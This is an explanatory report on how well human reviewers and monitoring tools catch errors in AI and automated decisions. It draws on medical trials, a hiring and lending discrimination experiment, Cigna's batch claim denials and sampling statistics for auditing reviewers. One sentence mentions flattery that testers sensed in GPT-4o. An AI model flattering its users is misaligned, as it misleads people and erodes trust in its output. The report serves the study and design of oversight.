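Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what persuades doctors to give up a correct answer. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it and gave a final answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

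In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the system's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that no citation supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed to support it.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so a physician who already found the system's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The result still matters for software that shows its sources, because a reviewer can check a citation, think it fits, and approve a wrong answer with more confidence.

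Some trials found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI, the AI system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 of those 120 met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. That is 10% of the system's errors, which is still far better than the mammography result. It is only 0.2% of all observations, partly because the system was rarely wrong. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* also found that doctors rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestion. The paper proposes that a fixed suggestion, rather than an open-ended chat, may have encouraged more deliberate use.

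An organisation cannot assume that its own staff would catch errors at the rates found in these studies. In the Pakistani trial, half the cases contained a planted error, and in the mammography study, almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong. Errors are usually rarer in routine work, so reviewers may be less vigilant there. But a doctor on a ward can examine the patient, which a written case does not allow.

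### Overriding that did not prevent discrimination

A reviewer can also disagree with an AI system often and still fail to correct its errors. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination in hiring and lending.

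The researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. They did timed sums, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI system to predict the results. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality among their inputs and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems used neither characteristic.

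Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair system and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade.

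Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the system graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

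The advice still affected who was chosen. Participants who decided alone favoured women and German applicants. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic system, participants discriminated against women and Italians. The advice had only a weak influence on each choice, but this was enough to change the overall pattern. Participants often overrode the advice, but they did not specifically override discriminatory recommendations, so its effect remained.

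The payment rules may help explain this. Participants earned more when the applicant they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by following either system than by using their own judgement. They had the authority to reject discriminatory advice but no financial reason to do so. Some real workplaces have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

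EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, along with feedback to decision-makers on their performance and possible biases, and continuous monitoring of outcomes. Its experiment did not test whether these measures work.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many US states require a health insurer to have a company doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors did this at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through a process called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

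Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") software checked claims against a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for denial, and a doctor signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Each month, the company sent its doctors a scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

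One of that doctor's denials concerned a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The patient, himself a physician, appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

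Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors for common procedures. On a fact page, Cigna says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims subject to this review, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. These figures don't measure how carefully doctors look at the claims PxDx denies.

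Cigna's PxDx system was a simple rule. Cigna says on its fact page that PxDx matches codes and involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. ProPublica calls it an algorithm, which is a reasonable word for a matching procedure, but also describes it as a list rather than a model trained on data. The case is therefore evidence about human review of automated decisions rather than the accuracy of AI. The speed of the reviews also doesn't prove that most denials were wrong, since a matching rule can be right without a doctor's help. ProPublica later reported on a letter from a member of Congress that cited a reversal rate of about 80% on appeal, but that rate was for requests for approval before treatment, a different process.

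Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that on 31 March 2025 the judge dismissed their claims for denial of benefits but gave them leave to amend. He let some plaintiffs' claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go forward because Cigna's own requirements called for a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. In August 2026, the parties were still exchanging evidence and coordinating witness interviews with a second class action in Connecticut (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

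### Can a requirement for human oversight do harm?

The signatures on Cigna's letters made the denials look like medical judgements. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that human oversight can also legitimise flawed systems in public bodies. He argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that these policies require, but an agency can still answer any objection by pointing to the person who checks the results. Whether the agency should use the system at all then gets less attention. Green proposes that agencies justify the use of an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

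Gaube and colleagues accept much of this. They cite Green's point that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control, and add that organisations can make individual overseers scapegoats for failures. But they conclude that organisations should design oversight better, with the right information, clear roles, enough time and a way to measure whether it reduces harm.

The experiments with radiologists and with human resources and banking staff support Green's claim that people often oversee algorithms badly. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine also found that people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it concerns how institutions behave rather than how well individuals judge. The Cigna case is an example, but a case from one insurer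 does not show how common the problem is.

Some evidence also supports the reply. The same article mentions UK child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. The pathologists rarely adopted the AI system's errors, and the dermatology physicians almost always resisted wrong advice when they could see that its citations did not support it. But few studies have compared well-designed oversight with poorly designed oversight, and some popular remedies have worked poorly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation. The Pakistani doctors were misled even after 20 hours of training.

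Green's objection is therefore strongest against oversight that an organisation has required but never tested. Walter (2023) concludes in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

### How to test reviewers

An organisation can test its reviewers with seeded errors, as the Pakistani trial did. The organisation plants known errors among ordinary cases, counts how many the reviewers find, and makes sure that none takes effect. If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 70%, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

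Planted errors need to resemble real ones in kind and frequency. If half the cases contain an error, reviewers will soon get suspicious, and the test will overstate how well they normally do. At a more realistic rate of one error per 100 cases, a reviewer who checks 100 cases a day needs 50 working days to see 50 planted errors. A team can pool its results to get an answer sooner, but the average may hide one weak reviewer. Planting errors also tests only whether reviewers catch the kinds of errors that somebody has thought of.

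In double review, two people check the same cases without seeing each other's decisions. Comparing their results can show roughly how many errors they missed, without anyone having to plant errors. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught 18 of the first one's 30, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. The first caught 18 of the second one's 24, or 75%. If their misses are independent, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18, or 40 errors. Together they found 36, so about four remain. But if both reviewers trust the system too much, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the estimated total will be too low.

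The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is much easier to collect because most software already records it. By itself, it is a poor measure of review quality. The table compares three invented reviews of 1,000 loan decisions.

| | Wrong decisions by the system | Errors the reviewer caught | Sound decisions the reviewer overrode | Override rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
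| Good system, attentive reviewer | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 2 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 15 | 5 | 2% | 85 |
| Poor system, reviewer who overrides often | 100 | 30 | 170 | 20% | 70 |

The first two reviewers have the same 2% override rate, but the inattentive one missed 85 errors and the attentive one missed only two. A manager who sees only that rate cannot tell them apart. A high override rate doesn't show that a reviewer is good at finding errors either. The third reviewer changed 200 decisions and caught 30 errors, only about 10 more than overriding 200 decisions at random would have caught. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, since it may mean that the system, the cases or the reviewers have changed.

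Time per case is most useful for identifying cases that were not properly reviewed. If a file takes two minutes to read and a reviewer approves it in five seconds, the reviewer has not read it. A longer time is much weaker evidence that the review was real, because the reviewer may have left the file open during a phone call. Averages can also mislead when a reviewer approves cases in batches, so the organisation should look at individual cases and at how many decisions the reviewer makes with a single click.

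Chanda and colleagues use two measures that together avoid the main weakness of the override rate. Reviewers answer before seeing the AI system's output and again afterwards. The first measure is how often reviewers who were initially wrong switch to the system's correct answer, and the second is how often reviewers who were initially right keep their answer when the system is wrong. A reviewer who always defers to the system would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who never defers would score the reverse. The dermatology physicians scored about 64% on the first and 65% on the second. A bank could run the same test on past loans whose outcomes it knows, but it would have no outcomes for the applicants it refused.

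## Do people and tools together do better than either alone?

Human reviewers and software both miss errors. Whether they do better together depends on how an organisation connects them. One mixed design catches more errors than people or software alone, while another catches fewer than either but needs far less staff time.

### Four ways to check 100,000 decisions

In this invented example, an AI system makes 100,000 decisions a month, and 1,000 of them (1%) are wrong. Reviewers spend three minutes on each case. In the cases they read, they catch 60% of the errors and mark 2% of the correct decisions as wrong. A monitoring tool catches 70% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct decisions.

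| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People-only: reviewers read every case | 600 | 400 | 1,980 | 5,000 |
| Tool-only: software acts on its own flags | 700 | 300 | 4,950 | None |
| Mixed, serial: reviewers read only the flagged cases | 420 | 580 | 99 | About 283 |
| Mixed, parallel: reviewers read every case, and either may raise an error | 880 | 120 | 6,831 | 5,000 |

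Serial checking catches an error only if the tool flags it and a reviewer then confirms it. The tool flags 5,650 cases, which contain 700 errors, and the reviewers confirm 60% of those errors. The joint catch rate is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, which is lower than either rate alone. False alarms also nearly disappear, because the tool and the reviewer must both mistake a sound decision for an error.

In parallel checking, an error escapes only if both the tool and the reviewer miss it. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, so 880 of the 1,000 errors are caught. However, a sound decision is wrongly flagged if either the tool or the reviewer marks it, and this happens to 6,831 sound decisions.

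Serial checking counts only the errors that both the reviewers and the tool detect, while parallel checking counts those that at least one detects. The two totals always add up to the sum of what the reviewers and the tool catch separately (420 + 880 = 600 + 700). False alarms follow the same rule. An organisation that says it monitors with "a mix of people and software" could therefore be catching more errors than before or fewer, depending on which design it uses.

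Which design is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If a missed error can injure someone, 6,831 false alarms may be acceptable. Catching 420 errors in 283 hours may be a good use of reviewers' time when a wrong answer causes only a minor inconvenience, since reviewers who read everything need 5,000 hours to catch 600. Serial checking frees more than 4,700 hours, some of which reviewers could spend on a sample of the unflagged cases.

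### When people and software miss the same errors

The figure of 880 assumes that reviewers find the errors the tool missed as easily as any others. Often they won't, because some errors are hard for both people and tools to detect. Suppose reviewers find only 30% of the 300 errors that the tool missed. They add 90, and the total for parallel checking falls to 790. If they still catch 600 errors overall, the other 510 must be among those the tool flagged, so the total for serial checking rises from 420 to 510.

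Breast screening offers some of the best evidence on whether people and tools do better together than alone, because many programmes have two people read each mammogram and follow-up later reveals many of the cancers they missed. In studies of AI in breast screening, the AI system reads mammograms instead of monitoring another system, so a missed cancer corresponds to an AI error that monitoring fails to catch.

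*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports a large overlap between the cancers that radiologists and the system catch and miss. The 10% of examinations that the system rated most suspicious included 92.8% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, but only 38.2% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some interval cancers may not have been visible on the earlier images, so these figures may exaggerate how often radiologists and the system miss the same detectable cancers.

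Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) found much less overlap in misses in a German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 15,356 women and together found 115 cancers. The average radiologist found 76.5% of these and the AI system 88.7%. If their misses were independent, one radiologist and the AI system together would have found about 97.3%, and they found 96.5%. Two radiologists would have found about 94.5%, but they found only 91.3%, so they shared more misses than a radiologist and the AI system did. The count excludes cancers that all three missed, so the true overlap is probably larger.

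The two radiologists and the AI system together found 10 more cancers than the radiologists alone. The number of cases sent to the meeting where doctors decide whom to recall for more tests also rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose from 689 to 838. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI system found were of a lower-risk type, while the 13 cancers it missed included four of an aggressive type. A catch rate that counts all errors equally would not show this difference.

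People and tools seem to overlap less in their false alarms than in their misses. Diagnostic Imaging (2025), a trade publication, describes a comparison in which radiologists and an AI system each raised a false alarm on 10% of examinations, with only 13% overlap. If either could trigger a recall, false alarms would nearly double. The alarms that both raised led to biopsies more often, and a substantial share involved high-risk lesions. These results support serial checking where unnecessary follow-up is the main concern.

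### What a flag does to a reviewer's attention

In the serial calculation, reviewers catch 60% of errors in flagged cases, the same rate as in ordinary ones. If a flag makes them look harder and they catch 90% of flagged errors, the total rises from 420 to 630. That is more than people catch alone, in about 6% of the time, but fewer than the 700 the tool catches alone. Reviewers who expect to find errors may also mark more sound decisions as wrong. If they did so in 10% of the flagged sound cases, false alarms would rise from 99 to 495.

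Reviewers are likely to pay closer attention to flagged cases. In the example, about one flagged case in eight contains an error, against one in 100 overall, so reviewers find errors often enough to stay alert. A flag may also show them which part of a file is suspicious. But about seven flags in eight are false alarms, and reviewers who have dismissed a long run of them may dismiss a real one too. Reviewers who also read unflagged cases may be tempted to hurry through them, because only about one in 315 is wrong.

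*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) measured reading times at German screening sites. The AI system tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the system had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on those in the alert group. Some of the gap must reflect how easy the images were, but if the normal tag also makes radiologists read faster, they could be less likely to find cancers the system missed.

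People may also give software's flags less weight than a colleague's. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, radiologists met to discuss every mammogram that a radiologist or the AI system had flagged. They recalled 14.2% of the women a radiologist had flagged but only 4.6% of those the AI system had flagged, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, although the AI system's flags had the higher predictive value. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the trial's initial results had already raised a concern that radiologists agreed with the AI system too often when its flag was wrong and too rarely when it was right.

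### Who has the last word

Parallel checking catches 880 errors only if every alarm is accepted. Most organisations would want someone to separate the 6,831 false alarms from the real errors, and that person can also dismiss correct warnings by mistake.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. One arm used the original decisions of two human readers, and the other replaced the second reader with an AI system. Pairs of readers then decided together whether to recall each woman whose case went to arbitration. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every recall.

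| | Two people | One person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate if either reader may recall | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Catch rate after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| False-alarm rate if either reader may recall | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| False-alarm rate after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The catch rates look low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, many of which nobody could have been expected to see. The AI system added almost 10 percentage points to the catch rate before arbitration but only 1.2 points after it, which could be chance. The arbitrators had dismissed most of the extra cancers along with most of the false alarms.

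The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI system, including 80 for cancers that were detected only after the screening round. Some of those decisions are understandable, because the AI system had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases in which the researchers knew the cancer's location. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still decided against a recall. Replacing the second reader halved the number of first-stage readings but increased arbitrations by 53%, which offset part of the saved work.

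*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports how cancers were missed when an AI system read first and a person read second. The second reader missed 45 cancers. The AI system had also missed 32 of these, but it had correctly flagged the other 13, and the second reader dismissed the flags. A better tool might have helped with the 32 that both missed. For the other 13, the organisation would need a better way to handle disagreement, such as a third opinion or a record of dismissed flags to compare with later outcomes.

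In the invented example, suppose reviewers read all 100,000 cases with the tool's flags in view and have the final say. If they catch 60% of errors with or without a flag, they find 600 of the 1,000 errors, and the tool has added nothing. If flags raise their catch rate to 90% on flagged cases, they find 810. But if they also become less careful with unflagged cases and catch only 30% of the errors there, the total falls to 720, just 20 more than the tool would have caught alone.

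### Experiments on joint decisions

Breast screening is one specialised task, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers many. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, which puts different measures of performance on one scale.

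On average across the experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI system did better, the combination performed worse than the AI system alone (g = −0.54). One research team used the same experimental design for several tasks, two of which illustrate this pattern.

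| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system. Participants who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, for example, had little basis for overruling the AI system. An organisation whose AI system is more accurate than its human reviewers should therefore be careful about letting them change any output, since they may introduce more errors than they remove.

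The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find studies and extract the data, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few of the experiments also tested the AI system alone. The researchers themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or extracted wrong figures. Still, the findings are similar to those of the earlier analysis, which covered a largely separate body of research.

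The two analyses agree less on what improves a combination of people and AI. In the earlier analysis, explanations from the AI system made no significant difference, while in the later one they were associated with larger gains over people alone. Dividing the work looked promising in both. Only three of the earlier experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task, too few for a firm result. In the later analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results relative to both people alone and whichever of people or AI did better alone. Studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so these results are a reason to test the idea but don't prove that it works.

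### Letting software choose which cases people see

Deferral is one way to divide the work. The AI system gives each case a score, and the organisation sets two thresholds. The system clears cases below the lower threshold, marks those above the upper one as suspicious, and defers the uncertain cases in between to a person. In serial checking, by contrast, people review the cases the tool marks as suspicious.

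In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used past German mammograms to simulate an AI system that decided the cases where it was confident and deferred the rest to a radiologist. On data from two screening sites not used in training, the AI system alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. It caught 84.6% of cancers, compared with the radiologist's 87.2%, and had a false-alarm rate of 8.7%, compared with 6.6%. With deferral, the catch rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's and the false-alarm rate was 1.0 point lower, while the system correctly cleared 63% of examinations. Deferral did better because the AI system was more accurate than radiologists on the cases where it was confident.

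The simulation assumed that radiologists would read the deferred cases as they had before, and it left out cancers that screening had missed. Vara, the company that makes the AI system, paid for the study. Google DeepMind (2023) reports a similar result for CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an AI tool and when to defer to a clinician. CoDoC cut false positives by 25% on a large set of UK mammograms in one scenario, but that scenario was also hypothetical, not live use.

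Radiologists later used Vara's system in practice at the 12 German sites that Eisemann and colleagues studied, and they still read every examination. With AI support, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in examinations that the system had tagged as normal.

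The researchers also recalculated the results as if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The detection rate was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15% lower. The 20 cancers would have been missed at that screening, but the alerts helped radiologists find more cancers than that. The study was observational, and radiologists chose when to use the AI system. The researchers adjusted for differences between readers and cases, which makes the comparison fairer, but not as fair as random assignment would.

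MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden, provides stronger evidence. Its final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In one group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and helped them detect cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The catch rate was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Interval cancers were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 without it.

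*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in the MASAI trial, a single radiologist read about 90% of examinations in the AI-supported group, and reading workload fell by 44.3%. The review also describes Denmark's programme, where AI support came with higher detection, fewer false positives and a 33.5% cut in reading work. MASAI shows that a well-designed combination of people and AI can do better than two radiologists. Because the trial had no group read by AI alone, it does not show whether the combination also did better than the better of people or AI alone, which combinations usually fail to do.

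*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, notes that the evidence for higher cancer detection rests on one randomised trial of one AI system in one country. It treats the larger gains from before-and-after comparisons with caution. Because the accuracy of AI systems varied so much between studies, the review advises each programme to validate a system on its own patients before relying on it.

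### From joint decisions to monitoring

In most of this research, a person and an AI system work on the same case and researchers score the final answer. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's input. Monitoring, by contrast, aims to catch faults in a system already in use.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, people and AI together outperform either alone. The meta-analyses test for synergy, so oversight may still be useful despite their negative average. A reviewer who stops a few disastrous outputs may be worth having even if average accuracy falls slightly, because the average counts a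 disastrous mistake the same as a trivial one.

There is little direct evidence on monitoring. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) searched for studies of healthcare AI in which clinicians correct or adjust a system after deployment, and only 15 of 3,466 records met its criteria. That subject is narrower than monitoring as a whole, but healthcare is also one of the most studied fields.

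The arithmetic of serial and parallel checking applies to any two imperfect detectors, including those at a bank or an insurer. The risk in arbitration that people will dismiss a tool's correct flags also exists there. But the rates from screening programmes do not transfer, because those programmes have specialist readers, an established routine for disagreements and years of follow-up, and a bank may have none of these.

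Shared blind spots may also be worse when one language model monitors another. *AutoAnalysis* used a model from a different family to audit its AI agents, but cautions that models from different families can still make similar errors. An organisation that checks an LLM judge against expert-graded answers can also use those answers to find which kinds of error the judge tends to miss.

None of these trials tested whether people would notice a fault that nobody had thought to look for, such as the flattery that some of OpenAI's testers sensed in GPT-4o. The judgements about unforeseen faults and accountability in the table below are therefore based on how the arrangements work and on individual cases. The numbers in the table come from the invented example.

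| | People-only | Tool-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 70% | Serial: 42%, or 63% if flags sharpen attention. Parallel: 88%, or 79% if misses overlap |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 4,950 | Serial: 99. Parallel: 6,831, unless someone sorts them |
| Speed | Minutes a case, plus any wait for a reviewer | Almost immediate for single cases; slower for drift, which needs a batch | Serial: only flagged cases wait for a person. Parallel: every case waits if approval comes first |
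| Cost | 5,000 review hours | No review hours, but staff must maintain the tool and deal with wrongly blocked decisions | Serial: about 283 review hours plus the tool. Parallel: 5,000 plus the tool |
| Ability to notice unforeseen faults | Good if reviewers have time to think about what they read | Poor, unless the fault changes something the tool measures | Serial: little better than tool-only. Parallel: close to people-only if reviewers still read unflagged cases with care |
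| Accountability | A named person decides, which means little without time and authority | Lies with whoever chose the tool and its thresholds, since nobody judged the case | Clear only if the rules say who answers for unflagged cases and for dismissed flags |

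## How much human review is enough, and what does it cost?

In the example of 100,000 monthly decisions, reviewers who read only the 5,650 flagged cases need about 283 hours. The tool misses 300 errors among the other 94,350 cases, an error rate of 0.32%. Unless reviewers also read a sample of the unflagged cases, the organisation cannot tell whether the tool missed 300 errors or 3,000.

The arithmetic is simplest if reviewers judge every case correctly and spend three minutes on each. The reviewers in this example catch only 60% of errors and wrongly mark 2% of sound decisions as errors, which changes several of the answers.

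### What a clean sample proves

If reviewers find no errors in a random sample, the cases they did not read may still contain some. By the rule of three, when n random cases contain no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. If a share p of all cases is wrong, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

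| Unflagged cases read, with no errors found | Review hours | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors that could remain among 94,350 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3% | About 2,830 |
| 300 | 15 | 1% | About 940 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.3% | About 280 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 0.1% | About 90 |

A clean sample of 300 may sound reassuring, but it is compatible with three times as many missed errors as the tool actually leaves.

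The same formula gives the number of cases reviewers must read to have a good chance of meeting an error. At an error rate of 0.32%, a random sample of about 940 unflagged cases has a 95% chance of containing at least one error, and contains three on average. Reading the sample takes 47 hours. Reviewers who catch only 60% of errors must read about 1,570 cases, which takes 78 hours, to have the same chance of noticing one. The rule of three divides 3 by the error rate to get the sample size, but these reviewers need to divide 5 by the error rate, because 3 divided by 0.6 is 5.

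The formula works only if reviewers choose cases at random, rather than picking those that look interesting or the first few each morning. Even a random sample with no errors is weak evidence about small groups. If 2% of the unflagged applicants come from one region, a sample of 940 will include about 19 of them. Finding no errors among those 19 shows only that the region's error rate is probably below about 15%.

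### Measuring the error rate with 2,000 reviews

An organisation may also want to estimate the overall error rate, for example to compare one month with the next. Suppose it has 100 hours of reviewer time, enough for 2,000 reviews. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, and about 95% of estimates lie within two standard errors of that value.

If the true error rate is 1%, an estimate from a simple random sample of 2,000 cases has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points (the square root of 0.01 × 0.99 / 2,000). Most estimates will therefore fall between about 0.6% and 1.4%. Only about 113 of the 2,000 will be flagged cases, although flagged cases contain 70% of the errors.

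In stratified review, the organisation samples flagged and unflagged cases separately. If reviewers read 1,000 of each, they will find errors in about 12.4% of the flagged cases and 0.32% of the unflagged ones. Simply pooling the two samples would give a misleading error rate of 6.4%. The organisation has to weight each result by the group's share of all decisions:

0.0565 × 12.4% + 0.9435 × 0.32% = 1.0%

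The standard error is now about 0.18 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 3,100 reviews to do as well.

| How the organisation divides 2,000 reviews | Flagged cases | Unflagged cases | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 113 | About 1,887 | 0.22 |
| Equal halves | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.18 |
| Most efficient split | About 520 | About 1,480 | 0.16 |

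The most efficient split puts more reviews into the unflagged group because it is 17 times as large, so an inaccurate estimate there distorts the total more. To find this split, the organisation needs rough estimates of both error rates, which it can get from last month's reviews.

If reviewers already read every flagged case, only the unflagged part of the estimate is uncertain. Reviewing the 940 unflagged cases as well takes 47 extra hours and gives a standard error of about 0.17 points. This is more precise than reviewing a separate random sample of 2,000 cases and takes less than half the time.

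All of these standard errors are valid only if reviewers make no mistakes. In a random sample of 2,000 decisions, the reviewers in the example would catch 12 of the 20 real errors and wrongly mark about 40 sound decisions as errors, so the apparent error rate would be 2.6% instead of 1%. Reviewing more cases would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this bias.

A second reader could check the 52 marked cases in under three hours. This would remove most of the false alarms but would not recover the eight missed errors. An organisation that has tested its reviewers with seeded errors and known sound cases can also correct the result arithmetically:

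true rate = (apparent rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected error rate here is (2.58% − 2%) / (60% − 2%), or 1%. When errors are rare, a small change in the reviewers' measured false-alarm rate can change this result a lot. If that rate had been 1.5% instead of 2%, the corrected figure would be 1.8%.

### Prediction-powered inference

The tool has labelled all 100,000 cases, while people have read only 2,000. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to use both sets of labels. The method takes the rate implied by the tool's labels for the unread cases and corrects it by the difference between human and tool labels in the sample people did read. If the sample is random and its human labels are correct, the estimate is right on average, however biased the tool is.

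A biased machine can still make the estimate less precise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, warn that with inaccurate predictions, the original method can produce wider intervals than human labels alone. They add a weight, λ, that determines how much the machine's labels count. For an error rate, the formula is:

estimate = error rate in the human sample + λ × (flag rate in the unread cases − flag rate in the human sample)

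A weight of 0 ignores the tool, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. Suppose the 2,000 cases that people read contain 22 errors (1.10%), and the tool flagged 120 of them (6.00%) but 5.64% of the remaining cases. The sample contains slightly too many flagged cases, so it probably also contains slightly too many errors. A weight of 1 lowers the estimate to 0.74%, which is too low. The best weight for this tool is about 0.12, which gives 1.06%, close to the true 1%.

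A weight of 1 would give a standard error of 0.51 percentage points, more than twice the 0.22 points from ignoring the tool. The best weight gives a standard error of 0.21 points, which reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by about 8% compared with ignoring the tool.

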